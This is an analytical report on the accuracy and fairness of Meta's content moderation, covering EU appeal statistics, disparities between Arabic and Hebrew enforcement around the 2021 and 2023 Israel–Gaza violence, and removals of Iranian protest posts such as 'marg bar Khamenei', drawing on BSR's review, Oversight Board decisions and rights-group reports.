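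| Rule | Posts removed | Removed by automation | Appeals | Restored, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% | 389,031 | 27% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 197,216 | 12% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 120,055 | 16% |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 511,211 | 71% | 86,075 | 41% |
| Violent and graphic content | 26,177 | 44% | 9,319 | 22% |

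The last column is approximate because some appeals and restorations concern posts that Meta removed before January, but the rule that enforces the banned-organisations list still stands out. Software made most of the removals under that rule, and Meta reversed about two in five of those that users appealed. Automation accounted for only one in nine removals for violence and incitement. Human reviewers presumably made most of the others, so if a user's slogan was wrongly removed under this rule in Europe in early 2025, a person was more likely to have misread it than a classifier. Meta has since handed much of its reviewing to language models.

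People who appeal are more likely to have a good case than people who don't, so 41% is not the error rate for all removals under the banned-organisations rule. It still shows that a platform-wide average of one in ten is a poor guide to the error rates for the rules that matter most at a protest.

The same report gives an overturn rate, the share of Facebook posts removed by automation that Meta later restored, for each of the EU's 24 official languages. The rate is lowest for Slovenian, at 5.9%, and highest for Maltese, at 24.7%. It is 10.7% for English, 15.7% for French, 20.6% for Spanish and 23.1% for Italian. All 24 rates exceed the combined 4.1%, which also covers Instagram and content other than ordinary posts.

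The rate seems to reflect more than how well the software understands a language, since Spanish and Italian have abundant training text but do no better than Slovenian. Italians may appeal more often, or Meta may reverse its decisions more readily in Italian. Meta calls the rate only "directionally approximate" because some restored posts did break the rules and some mistakes are never corrected. A low rate can mean that the software is accurate or that users have given up appealing. Meta also uses appeals to detect faulty automated tools, which works less well where people do not appeal.

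### What the figures leave out

The EU list has no Arabic, Persian, Burmese or Amharic, and none of Meta's announced precision figures is specific to one country or crisis. Companies can produce country figures, as TikTok has for Saudi Arabia. It restored 146,314 of the 2.9 million videos it removed there in the last quarter of 2025, according to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA*. This is about 5%, close to the worldwide share, but it counts only the mistakes that TikTok corrected. Finding the rest would require an independent sample of removed posts from a particular place and week.

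Meta's precision figure also covers only removals. In the EU in the first half of 2025, Facebook demoted 284,781 posts as violent or graphic, almost eleven times as many as it removed in that category. Meta reversed 59% of the demotions that users challenged, compared with 22% of the challenged removals. The difference is large, although a reversed demotion is harder to interpret because a demoted post need not have broken any rule.

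The precision figure does not count lost accounts either. Constantin reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (July 2026) that Meta's AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that an appeal often led only to more AI. Facebook terminated 108.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, nearly all automatically and mostly under its account integrity rules. It restored 861,537 after appeals, or 23% of those appealed.

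These statistics all measure errors against the platforms' own rules, so they don't include rights errors. However, Meta's newsworthy allowance lets it leave up a post that breaks a rule when the public interest outweighs the harm. Meta documented 44 uses of this exception between June 2024 and June 2025, 20 of them for politicians.

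## Was Arabic and Palestinian content removed more than Hebrew content?

The available evidence supports fair confidence that in May 2021 Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user and missed more violations in Hebrew, though by how much is unknown. This evidence comes from a consultancy that saw some of Meta's internal data, from Oversight Board cases and from users who volunteered their removed posts. Meta's EU error rates do not cover either language. Many more cases are documented for the war that began in October 2023, but the main studies do not compare the two languages.

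### One word added to a news report

On 10 May 2021, after weeks of protests over the planned eviction of Palestinian families from the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood of East Jerusalem, Israeli forces raided the Al-Aqsa Mosque. The Al-Qassam Brigades, the armed wing of Hamas, told Israel to withdraw its soldiers from the mosque and the neighbourhood by 6 p.m. Al Jazeera's Arabic Facebook page reported the ultimatum. A user in Egypt with more than 15,000 followers shared the report and added one word, "ooh".

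The Oversight Board's *Shared Al Jazeera post* describes a Facebook user who shared a post from Al Jazeera, which another user in Egypt reported as terrorism. An Arabic-speaking reviewer in North Africa removed the shared post. When the user appealed, a routing error sent it to a reviewer in Southeast Asia who spoke no Arabic and upheld the removal using a machine translation. Facebook barred the user from posting for three days and from livestreaming and advertising for 30 days. Al Jazeera's own post stayed up. Facebook's cross-check system protected Al Jazeera's page but not ordinary users who shared its posts.

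Human reviewers made both decisions, and Facebook could not explain either because it does not require reviewers to record their reasons. The written rule probably contributed to the error. It banned sharing a listed group's official messages, with exceptions for news reporting and neutral discussion. But Facebook had told the Board in an earlier case that it treated a quotation from a listed person as support unless the user made some other purpose explicit. The comment "Ooh" did little to explain the user's purpose, and the Board found it understandable that reviewers working under time pressure had misjudged the post.

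Facebook restored the post once the Board took the case. The Board had received complaints that Facebook removed too much Palestinian content while leaving up threats against Palestinians, and it noted criticism that the company did too little about incitement against Israeli civilians. One post could not show whether either criticism was right. The Board recommended that an independent body examine whether Facebook had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, including in its use of automation, and publish the results.

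### What BSR found

Meta commissioned the review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its findings in September 2022. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the company's decisions. It also analysed internal data on Arabic and Hebrew cases from Israel and Palestine, and looked at individual removals and account restrictions.

BSR found over-removal and under-removal in both languages. Over-removal was greater in Arabic, after adjusting for the different numbers of Arabic and Hebrew speakers in Israel and Palestine, while under-removal was greater in Hebrew. Meta's systems also detected possible violations, before anyone reported them, at significantly higher rates in Arabic than in Hebrew. But Meta also wrongly removed Israelis' posts and restricted their accounts, and it left up incitement against Israelis and praise for Hamas.

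Part of the explanation is that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so no such classifier could wrongly flag harmless Hebrew posts or detect Hebrew threats. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the violence.

BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because the dialect is less common and because the training data probably reproduced the mistakes of reviewers who did not know it. Meta may also have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke a different dialect. Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel, so a Hebrew reviewer was likely to know both the language and the context. Internal Facebook documents had already described how both software and reviewers struggled with Arabic dialects, according to MPR News' *Facebook's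 language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021).

The number of cases rose during this period, by up to ten times on the busiest days, and Meta did not have enough reviewers in Arabic or Hebrew. Wrongful removals also brought strikes, which could make an account harder to find or push its later posts down other people's feeds. Meta notified users when it made their accounts harder to find, but not when it pushed their posts down. Users who never appealed kept their strikes.

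BSR also traced the blocking of the hashtag #AlAqsa, which Eidelman attributed to a filter's misclassification, to a worker in Meta's outsourced services. The worker was copying terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and mistakenly added #AlAqsa to a block list. The software applied the list and hid the hashtag, which refers to one of Islam's holiest sites, from search results. Meta learned of the block on 11 May, the day after the raid on the mosque.

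Some of what Palestinians experienced as censorship had more general causes. A fault on 5 and 6 May stopped Instagram users around the world from posting stories that reshared other posts. Meta had also reduced the reach of all repeatedly reshared content in Israel and Palestine to lower the risk of violence.

### Bias without intent

BSR found unintentional bias at Meta. Rules or practices that looked neutral, or that Meta had adopted for legal reasons, affected Palestinians and Arabic speakers differently. BSR found no sign that Meta or its employees set out to harm or favour a group.

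The banned-organisations list is the clearest case. Meta builds it partly on US terrorist designations, and BSR noted that legal designations around the world focus disproportionately on groups and people who identify as Muslim. Hamas was on the list, and it also governed Gaza. The rule had no exception for praising a listed group's work in government, so a Gaza resident who praised the authorities for repairing a water main would violate it, while an Israeli could praise the Israeli government for the same thing without risk. Violations also carried particularly steep penalties.

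Many of the removals this rule required were rights errors, which better software would not have prevented. Civil society groups also told BSR that Meta had left some violent Israeli extremist groups off the list. BSR did not think Meta needed to list equal numbers from each side, but warned that leaving out known groups might amount to discrimination.

### How large was the difference?

BSR published no rates. It said that Meta's data was not good enough for detailed public disclosure and that its own findings were not an audit. It also had no figures for how often people writing in each language broke the rules, so a higher removal rate in Arabic could reflect more violations, more mistakes or both.

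BSR measured wrongful removals per user, which can be interpreted in more than one way. In a hypothetical example, Arabic speakers post five times as much about a crisis as Hebrew speakers do.

| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmless posts | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmless posts removed | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful removals per 1,000 users | 50 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |

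Arabic speakers lose five times as many harmless posts per head, although a harmless post has the same chance of removal in either language. That would be a heavy burden on the people with the most to report, but it wouldn't show that the system was less accurate in Arabic. BSR's evidence about dialects and reviewers suggests that accuracy did differ. However, BSR presented the dialect problem as a possible cause for Meta to investigate, and nobody has published a test of it.

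### Lower thresholds in October 2023

In its first response to BSR, Meta (2022) said it had launched a Hebrew classifier. A year later Hamas attacked Israel, and Israel began a military campaign in Gaza. Soon after the attack, according to the Middle East Institute, Meta admitted internally that it was not using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data.

The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) reports that Meta made its automatic filters stricter after hateful comments surged following the attack. When the comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, Meta made the filters stricter again, but only there. According to Ynetnews' summary of the article, *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Meta first lowered the threshold from an 80% risk of a violation to 40%. Violent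 content fell in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt but not in the Palestinian territories, so Meta lowered the threshold for Palestinians to 25%.

At a threshold of 25%, the software hides comments that it rates as probably harmless. Setting the threshold there implies a judgment about how much worse it is to miss a threat than to hide a harmless comment. If the scores are accurate, hiding 300 comments that score between 25% and 40% would catch about 100 that break the rules and also hide about 200 harmless ones. Comments with the same scores could stay up if they were posted elsewhere in the region.

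Meta told the Journal that more comments from Palestinians broke its rules, so it needed a lower threshold to get the same result as in other places. This can count as equal treatment if the aim is to leave roughly the same amount of hateful material visible everywhere. But it is hard to reconcile with Meta's public promise to apply its policies equally, and an employee complained on an internal forum that what the company said and did seemed "completely opposed".

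Meta's defence also has a technical weakness. A place with more violations should produce more high-scoring comments, but the 40% threshold would already have caught those. The remaining violations were the ones the software had trouble distinguishing from harmless comments, and the Journal reported that Meta's tools struggled with Palestinian Arabic. Meta therefore extended automatic action to the scores it had least reason to trust. This may still have stopped some threats, but no one outside the company can say how many, or how many ordinary comments it also caught.

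Meta gave a less specific account to the Oversight Board, which reported that Meta had temporarily lowered the thresholds for its rules on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment. The change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. The Board was concerned with removals, so this account may describe different systems from the comment filters in the Journal's report. Meta had not restored the earlier thresholds by 11 December, two months after the attack.

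### Software removed evidence from both sides

The Board's first two expedited decisions concern one video from each side of the war and show two ways automation can go wrong.

In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video that seemed to show the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. People, including children, lay on the ground injured or apparently dead. The caption, in Arabic and English, condemned the attack and tagged human rights and news organisations. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, a classifier removed the post for graphic violence, and Meta automatically rejected the user's appeal because of a high classifier score. No person reviewed the video at either stage.

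The rule prohibited videos showing visible internal organs outside a medical setting. Once the Board took the case, Meta said it could not be sure whether this video showed any, and restored it behind a warning screen. The Board suggested that the lowered threshold may have made the error more likely, but Meta had described the classifiers' confidence as high, so the video might have been removed under the old threshold too. Meta's handling of the appeal was the larger failure, because the user was asking someone to check the first decision and Meta relied on the software's score again.

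The other video showed a woman begging her Hamas kidnappers not to kill her as they drove her away on a motorbike. A Facebook user posted it about a week after the attack, with a caption urging people to watch it to understand what had happened. Meta had stored a copy of the video in a matching bank, and the software removed the post. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* found that the removal followed Meta's written rule exactly. The rule banned footage showing visible victims at the moment of a designated terrorist attack, even when people shared it to condemn the attack.

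The Board thought the strict rule was justified at first. Hamas and another armed group were broadcasting videos of hostages, and people feared that footage of executions would follow. The laws of war also protect hostages from public display. But families, including that of the woman on the motorbike, then began sharing these videos to campaign for the hostages' release. By continuing to enforce the ban, Meta was silencing people who were trying to save their relatives.

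Meta started to allow such videos around 20 October, but only from accounts on its cross-check lists. It extended the exception to all accounts on 16 November, but only for new posts, and announced the change on 5 December. The Board accepted that a gradual introduction was reasonable but found this one too slow. It also objected that cross-check, which Meta presents as a way to prevent mistakes, had given selected users a more permissive rule.

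After restoring the two videos, Meta kept both out of recommendations. The Board called this demotion disproportionate because adults could already choose whether to click through the warning screen. But it credited Meta for withholding strikes when a matching bank removed a post, which kept people from losing their accounts under a strict rule.

Other cases also do not fit a pattern of bias against one side. Meta wrongly removed two posts describing sexual violence by Hamas militants, and reversed those decisions after the Oversight Board raised the appeals. In another group of cases, users asked Meta to remove three posts supporting Palestinians. According to the Oversight Board, an automated tool closed their appeals without human review, and the posts stayed up. The Board chooses cases partly for what they illustrate, so the number of cases on each side does not measure how often each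 side lost posts.

### A thousand cases of suppressed speech

Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) contains the largest collection of cases from this period. In October 2023 the organisation asked people on Instagram, X and TikTok to send it examples of online censorship related to Israel and Palestine. It published the request in English, Arabic and Hebrew and invited reports about any viewpoint. By 28 November it had received 1,285 reports. Researchers checked screenshots, platform notices and the surrounding context, then excluded reports with too little evidence and posts that might count as incitement, which left 1,050 cases. Meta had removed or suppressed peaceful support for Palestinians in 1,049 of them, and the other concerned a post supporting Israel.

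Meta most often cited its rule against spam, which it used in hundreds of cases to remove slogans and comments such as "Free Palestine" and "Ceasefire Now". Its systems may have been reacting to the repetition, much as they reacted to the surge of Black Lives Matter posts in 2020, but Human Rights Watch could not inspect the systems to check this. Dozens of users also had trouble sharing or commenting on the organisation's request for evidence, which Instagram marked as spam.

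Some of the other errors are harder to explain, such as Meta's removal of images of clothed, dead Palestinians under its rule on adult nudity. In hundreds of cases, Meta removed posts or restricted accounts over neutral mentions of Hamas, which its rules allowed. In more than 300 cases, users provided evidence that they had no working way to appeal. Instagram's tool also translated some Palestinians' profiles containing the Arabic phrase for "praise be to God" and a Palestinian flag as "Palestinian terrorists". Meta blamed the translation on a bug and apologised.

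Human Rights Watch concluded that the censorship was "systemic and global". The cases show that similar mistakes happened repeatedly in many countries, but not how common the mistakes were, because nobody knows how many comparable posts Meta left alone. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that Meta allowed a significant amount of pro-Palestinian speech.

The ratio of 1,049 to one is even less informative, because it depends on who saw the request, trusted the organisation and chose to respond. The request did reach people in Israel, but Human Rights Watch warned that its cases did not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship. Most of the posts were also in English, so the report is mainly evidence about how Meta treated a political position and does not show whether Arabic fared worse than Hebrew.

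### What Arabic speakers made of 448 removed posts

Organisations that collect complaints usually judge them themselves. In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) instead asked people to judge posts that they did not know Facebook had removed.

On 23 May 2021 the researchers published a form asking Arab users for posts that Facebook had deleted and that had led to a restriction on their accounts. One researcher shared the form with about 10,000 Facebook followers, and users reshared it more than 1,300 times. The team received 588 responses within two weeks and kept 448 after discarding those that only described a post or lacked necessary details.

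About 82% of the posts concerned the conflict. The largest share, 41% of all posts, was about Palestinian armed and political groups such as Hamas, and their leading figures. Another 28% discussed Jews or Zionists, mostly with hostility. The remaining posts about the conflict concerned Palestine or Israel more generally. Of the full sample, 44% came from Egypt and only 4% from Palestine. Two thirds of the users had appealed, and 16 of those who appealed, about one in twenty, had succeeded.

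The researchers then hired 106 people from Arab countries through Appen, a company that supplies workers for labelling data. Ten people judged each post. They received an Arabic translation of a short summary of Facebook's rules and decided whether the post broke any of them. They also answered a separate question about whether they personally thought it should be removed. To check that the workers were paying attention, the researchers mixed in 50 posts with obvious answers and discarded the work of anyone who got more than a fifth of them wrong. Those who passed averaged 94%.

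Of the 4,480 judgements, 59% found no violation, and 71% were against removing the post. The votes on individual posts were spread as follows, with unanimous votes also counted in the rows for seven or more.

| Votes from ten people | Does it break the rules? | Should it be removed? |
|---|---|---|
| All ten said yes | 44 posts (10%) | 6 posts (1%) |
| Seven or more said yes | 147 (33%) | 72 (16%) |
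| Between four and six said yes | 65 (15%) | 98 (22%) |
| Seven or more said no | 236 (53%) | 278 (62%) |
| All ten said no | 125 (28%) | 155 (35%) |

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.52 for the question about the rules, which is moderate, and 0.37 for personal opinion. Even people who shared a language and had the same summary often disagreed. Some of Facebook's apparent mistakes are therefore posts with no clear right answer, but the 125 posts in which nobody found a violation are not among them.

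The results by topic suggest that the annotators were not simply partisan. They were much more willing to find violations in posts about Jews, Israel, religious minorities and gay people. Eight out of ten wanted to remove a post that said "God damn the Jews". The annotators disagreed with Facebook mainly about posts that supported Palestinians or the groups fighting Israel.

One of these was a prayer for God's mercy on Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. No annotator thought it should be removed. Their summary of the rules prohibited praise for people engaged in terrorism but did not include Meta's list, so they had to decide for themselves whether Yassin counted, while Meta could rely on the list. When the annotators saw no violation in such a post, they may have been disagreeing with a rule that Facebook's reviewers were applying correctly.

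The published totals allow a rough estimate. About 184 posts were about Palestinian armed and political groups, so at least 52 of the 236 posts that the annotators clearly cleared were about something else. Even if Facebook was right about all 184, the list cannot explain the disagreement over those 52, which make up about one in nine of the whole sample. One of the posts Facebook deleted urged the education of Muslim women.

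The study does not give an error rate for Facebook's Arabic moderation. Its participants were volunteers, 93% of whom considered Facebook "highly biased", and people who thought Facebook was right to delete their posts had little reason to take part. Two of the three researchers disclosed that they sympathised with the Palestinians. To test whether the posts were genuine, the researchers published ten of them from a new account, which Facebook banned the next day. The ban suggests that something in the ten posts broke the rules as Facebook applied them, but it does not verify the other 438. The study also does not distinguish removals by software from removals by reviewers.

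The study's largest gap is its lack of matching Hebrew posts. Israelis might have disagreed with Facebook just as often about their own removed posts, which would point to a general problem with Facebook's rules or enforcement. The researchers make the same point about their lack of non-Arab annotators. A fair comparison would need random samples of removed and surviving posts in both languages from the same weeks, which only Meta has.

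Meta has not closed the gap between its moderation of Arabic and Hebrew. *Documents reveal Meta's bias in moderating Arabic content over Hebrew* (The New Arab, 2024) describes an August 2024 Guardian report based on internal documents and the account of a former employee, who said that Meta evaluated its moderation of the two languages differently. The documents showed no "policy precision" measure for Hebrew, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta replied that it measured accuracy in Hebrew in several ways, including evaluation by Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors. Under the rules in the documents, reviewers had to remove "boycott Jewish shops" and "boycott Muslim shops" but could leave up "boycott Arab stores".

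### The word "shaheed"

The rule against praising listed people causes the most trouble with the Arabic word "shaheed". It is usually translated as "martyr", but people also use it for someone who died in an accident or as a bystander in an attack. Meta treated the word as praise whenever a user applied it to someone on its banned-organisations list, and removed the post. A journalist reporting the death of a Hamas official could therefore break the rule by using an ordinary word for someone who has died.

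Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice, and in March 2024 the Board recommended ending the blanket ban, which it considered disproportionate. According to Meta, the word led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The Board proposed that Meta remove these posts only when they broke another rule or contained a sign of violence, such as an image of a weapon, a call to take up arms or a reference to a designated attack. Magdy and colleagues note that Meta lifted the ban in July 2024, except for posts that otherwise violate its standards.

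Removals that the old ban required followed Meta's rule, so its accuracy figures would not have counted them as mistakes.

### What the law requires and what Meta has changed

Meta has a serious argument that US law accounts for some of the difference. As a US company, it must obey a law against giving "material support" to groups the US lists as foreign terrorist organisations, including Hamas. Ignoring that list to treat both sides more evenly could expose a platform to legal penalties. BSR named Meta's legal obligations as one reason for the higher detection rates in Arabic.

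It remains unclear how much content the law requires Meta to remove. BSR referred to Meta's "interpretation" of its legal obligations and asked the company to explain that interpretation publicly. It also suggested that Meta fund research on what material support means on social media. Meta agreed to part of the first request and refused the second, saying that it relied on its own lawyers and did not direct or fund legal guidance for other companies. Neither Meta's lack of a Hebrew classifier nor its hiding of a mosque's name was required by any terrorism law.

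Meta has never accepted BSR's conclusions, and it states in its published responses that they are not an admission of any finding. But it has acted on many of the recommendations. Contractors now need approval from an internal team to add words to a block list, which should prevent another error like the one with #AlAqsa.

In its final update, Meta (2025) reported that it had "fully implemented" 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations by June 2025. One was still in progress, and Meta had dropped four. The total is somewhat generous, because Meta's definition of a completed recommendation includes partly implemented ones, and four of the 16 were things Meta said it was already doing before the review.

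The most promising change is a system, in use since November 2024, that detects which dialect of Arabic a post uses and prioritizes sending it to reviewers who are likely to understand it. This addresses one of the main causes that BSR proposed. Meta expects the system to reduce errors, but its update includes no measurements from before or after the change. The benefit also depends on posts reaching human reviewers, and Meta has since given much of the reviewers' work to language models.

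Two of the recommendations Meta abandoned would have made problems easier to identify. Meta will not extend its more specific explanations for strikes to areas that still lack them, because it has other priorities. It also will not track how much hateful content targets particular groups, such as Jews, Muslims or Arabs, citing limited resources. BSR could not establish whether antisemitic content rose in May 2021 because Meta did not count it separately.

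### Requests from the Israeli government

Israel's Cyber Unit, part of the State Attorney's Office, asks platforms to remove posts it believes break their rules. Compliance is voluntary, and the requests involve no court order. According to press reports cited by Human Rights Watch, the unit sent platforms 9,500 requests between 7 October and mid-November 2023, about 60% of them to Meta. An Israeli official said the platforms complied with 94% of the requests.

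Such a high compliance rate could mean that the unit was good at finding posts that broke the rules, which during those weeks included real incitement and praise for the attack. It could also mean that Meta deferred to a government. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the posts.

The requests could produce unequal results even if Meta judged each one correctly. If a government office searches for violations mainly on one side, Meta will find and remove more violations from that side, unless somebody reports the other side's posts on a similar scale.

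In the Al Jazeera case, the Oversight Board asked Facebook how many official and unofficial requests it had received from Israel during the conflict, and how many it had granted. Facebook replied that no government had made a valid legal request about the post under review, and declined to answer the rest. In 2021 it committed to publishing the number of government requests in each country and how it responded. This is the only BSR recommendation still in progress. As of June 2025, Meta was evaluating how to build the internal records needed to count these removals, and it gave no date for publishing the numbers.

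## What happened to posts about protests in Iran?

Meta publishes no error rate for Persian or Arabic, so outsiders learn about its moderation of Iranian posts mainly from individual cases and complaints. In the best-documented case, a human reviewer removed a protest post because an internal rule required it, and software closed the user's appeal before anyone read it. People in Iran have few other places to post. The state tightly controls traditional media, has banned Facebook since 2009, and blocked Instagram in September 2022. Many people use software to get around these blocks.

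### The cartoon

In mid-July 2022, a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, in a public group for supporters of freedom in Iran. His beard formed a fist around a blindfolded woman in a hijab, with a chain around her ankles. In a Persian caption, the user aimed the slogan "marg bar" at both the government and Khamenei, calling the government anti-women and Khamenei filthy. The post appeared a few days before Iran's National Day of Hijab and Chastity, which critics of the compulsory hijab use to protest.

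The slogan literally means "death to" but is often used to mean "down with". Protesters had used it against Khamenei in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021. Linguists told the Oversight Board that people usually mean it as criticism of him and his government, not as a threat to his safety.

Another user reported the post as hate speech. One of Meta's reviewers decided that it broke the rule against violence and incitement instead, and Meta took it down. The removal automatically led to a strike against the poster. Because the poster had earlier strikes, it also led to a seven-day ban on creating anything on Facebook and a 30-day ban on posting or commenting in groups. Meta told the poster only about the seven-day ban.

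The user appealed within hours. Meta's software closes appeals without review if they score too low on signals such as the type of content, how widely it has spread and how long ago the user posted it, and it closed this one. Meta told the user this was because of a shortage of reviewers during the COVID-19 pandemic, an explanation the Board called misleading. Meta told the Board that it assigns extra reviewers to Persian because events in Iran cause surges in posts.

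When the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the post again. It still thought the caption broke the rule, but it restored the post under its newsworthiness allowance, the exception for posts in the public interest. By then it was August, the hijab day had passed, and both bans had expired.

### A formula for reviewers

Meta's internal guidance usually allowed posts that said "death to" somebody, because the phrase expressed a wish and named no method of violence. The exception was for "high-risk" people, and the confidential list of categories included heads of state, candidates for that office, targets of past assassination attempts, activists and journalists. Reviewers had to remove any post that said "death to" someone in these categories, even if the rest of the post made clear that the author meant no threat.

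The reviewer applied this formula correctly, but it did not appear in the public version of the rule. That version banned threats that could lead to death, and its introduction said that Meta would consider language and context. The Board found that the cartoon did not break the public rule, because the slogan was political rhetoric and posed very little risk of inciting violence. The removal was therefore a mistake under the public rule, and although it followed the instructions given to reviewers, it still infringed the user's rights.

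The formula had some merit. Meta told the Board that it needed "bright-line" rules that large numbers of reviewers could apply, though it admitted that such rules sometimes remove speech its specialists would find harmless. The Board agreed that context could make the same words dangerous. "Marg bar Salman Rushdie" would be a serious matter, given the religious decree calling for the novelist's death and the recent attempt on his life. The Board also thought that calls for the death of American politicians during an event like the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 should be removed quickly. It concluded that no single rule for the phrase could work everywhere. It objected that the formula left reviewers no room to recognise a protest slogan, even when the target was a head of state who was using force against the protesters.

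### The exception that Meta stopped making

Meta's internal policy teams could already make exceptions to its rules. A "narrow" allowance restores one post, while a "scaled" allowance permits a phrase for everyone, usually for a limited time. The teams had issued scaled allowances for "death to Khamenei" three times, during protests over fuel prices in 2019, an election in 2021, and protests over water shortages in 2021.

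Meta made no exceptions for the Khamenei slogan in 2022. It told the Board that it had become more hesitant to make them after public criticism of its decision to temporarily allow "death to" statements following Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In May 2022 it instructed staff to remove the slogan without giving a strike, but only its internal teams could withhold the strike. Well-known accounts whose posts went to those teams may have benefited, while the person who posted the cartoon got the full penalty.

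From 12 May, during protests over rising prices, people posting in Persian about the demonstrations reported mass takedowns on Instagram. The Wire's *How Instagram Is Failing Protesters in Iran* linked the takedowns to Meta's retreat from exceptions after the Ukraine controversy. Meta's later statements to the Board support this explanation, at least for posts containing the slogan.

Sinaiee (2022), writing for the broadcaster Iran International, reported that the takedowns also affected 1500Tasvir, a collective that documents protests. The group said it could no longer open the videos that people in Iran sent to its Instagram account. In January, Instagram had removed posts with the hashtag #IWillLightACandleToo, which many people were using to commemorate the 176 people who died when Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down a passenger plane in 2020.

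Some users suspected Iranians who worked as reviewers for Meta's subcontractor. The BBC then reported claims that Iranian intelligence officials had tried to bribe reviewers. Some reviewers described offers of 5,000 to 10,000 euros to delete accounts critical of the government, according to Android Central's *Iran officials reportedly bribed some Instagram moderators to remove accounts*. Meta denied the allegations. The reported offers do not show that anyone took the money, and no bribe was needed to get the slogan removed because Meta's guidance already required it.

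On 9 June 2022, the rights organisations ARTICLE 19, Access Now and the Center for Human Rights in Iran issued a joint statement, which the Center published as *Rights Groups Call on Meta to Fix Persian Content Moderation for Instagram* (2022). Digital Journal reported that the groups complained of Instagram's "deficit in trust and transparency" among Persian speakers and said they had raised their concerns with a Meta content policy manager.

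The complaints grew in September, when Jina Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old woman arrested for wearing an "improper" hijab, died in police custody and protests spread across the country. Manoto TV, a Persian-language station in London with 10 million Instagram followers, said Meta had removed many of its protest videos and prevented it from publishing new ones. According to RFE/RL, one of the deleted videos showed a crowd chanting "death to the killer patrols", meaning the morality police. A police patrol does not obviously belong to any of the high-risk categories Meta described to the Board. If Meta removed the video because of the chant, a human reviewer or an automated system may have applied the formula too broadly.

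Meta made one exception that month, on 23 September, when it allowed Iranians to post "I will kill whoever kills my sister/brother". The Board found this hard to reconcile with the continued ban on the Khamenei slogan, since "I will kill" is the more direct threat.

Nobody outside Meta knows how many Persian posts it removed in 2022. Researchers working for the Oversight Board counted 400 public Facebook posts and 1,046 public Instagram posts with the hashtag #MetaBlocksIranProtests between July and October. These were complaints, and they don't show how many posts Meta removed, because one removal could prompt many complaints or none. The Board thought people had used the slogan many thousands of times in recent months. Meta gave it figures on related hashtags but asked it to keep them confidential. Meta only partly answered the Board's questions about how accurately it enforced the rule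 on threats in Persian and whether software closed Persian appeals more often than English ones, so the suspicion that Persian speakers fared worse than others remains untested.

### Whether Meta needed to read minds

On 9 January 2023 the Oversight Board overturned the removal. It also rejected Meta's use of a newsworthiness allowance to restore the post, because a post that breaks no rule doesn't need one. The distinction mattered because Meta had issued only 68 such allowances worldwide in the year to June 2022, and the one for the cartoon did not cover anyone else who had written the same words. The Board asked Meta to permit the slogan at protests in Iran and to reverse the penalties for it. It also asked Meta to have its software account for the topic's sensitivity and the likelihood of a mistake before closing an appeal.

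Meta agreed to allow the slogan on 23 January, well before its deadline. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran’s Supreme Leader*, Meta defended its earlier caution by citing "our limited ability to know someone's intent". That reason is less persuasive for this slogan than for a stranger's threat against a named person in words a reviewer has never seen before. To make the decision for everybody, Meta had to know how Iranian crowds use the phrase, but not what each person who typed it was thinking. It had already allowed the slogan during three earlier periods of unrest, and its specialists judged the cartoon's risk of violence to be low.

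Meta also searched for old strikes based on the slogan and reversed them. It introduced a system that automatically restores an appealed post when a score indicates the removal was very probably a mistake, and ranks the remaining appeals for review. It declined to publish the criteria for closing an appeal without review.

The exception seems to have had some effect. Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* describes how the Board used CrowdTangle, a Meta research tool, to count posts containing the slogan before and after the decision. The Board found a statistically significant increase of about 30% on Instagram, but no statistically significant change in Facebook groups and pages. The Instagram increase could have had other causes, such as more people wanting to post the slogan. The Facebook result is another reason for caution, because the exception applied there too.

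The exception also covered only one phrase. Later in 2023, Meta removed a video of an Iranian man confronting a woman who was not wearing a hijab. According to Meta's *Iranian Woman Confronted on Street* (2023), the caption praised the courage of Iranian women and added, "It is not far to make you into pieces." The Oversight Board overturned that removal as well in its decision *Iranian Woman Confronted on Street*, because it found that the statement was figurative and not a credible threat.

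### Did the exception last until 2026?

Large protests began again in late December 2025 and peaked in early January, when security forces carried out mass killings and the government shut down the internet. The Oversight Board's *Pro-Iranian Government Posts* (2026) cites reported death tolls from 5,000 to more than 20,000.

It is unclear whether Iranians could post "marg bar Khamenei" during those weeks without getting a strike from Meta. Meta had allowed the slogan "in the context of the ongoing protests" of January 2023 and gave no end date. The wording could cover later protests, or the exception could have lapsed when the first ones died down. The Board had asked Meta to announce how long such allowances last and when they expire, but Meta replied in 2023 that it had no plans to share this.

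A clearer general rule would have made the exception unnecessary. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said it was still evaluating its approach to "calls for death", three years after the Board asked it to explain when people may use such language about heads of state.

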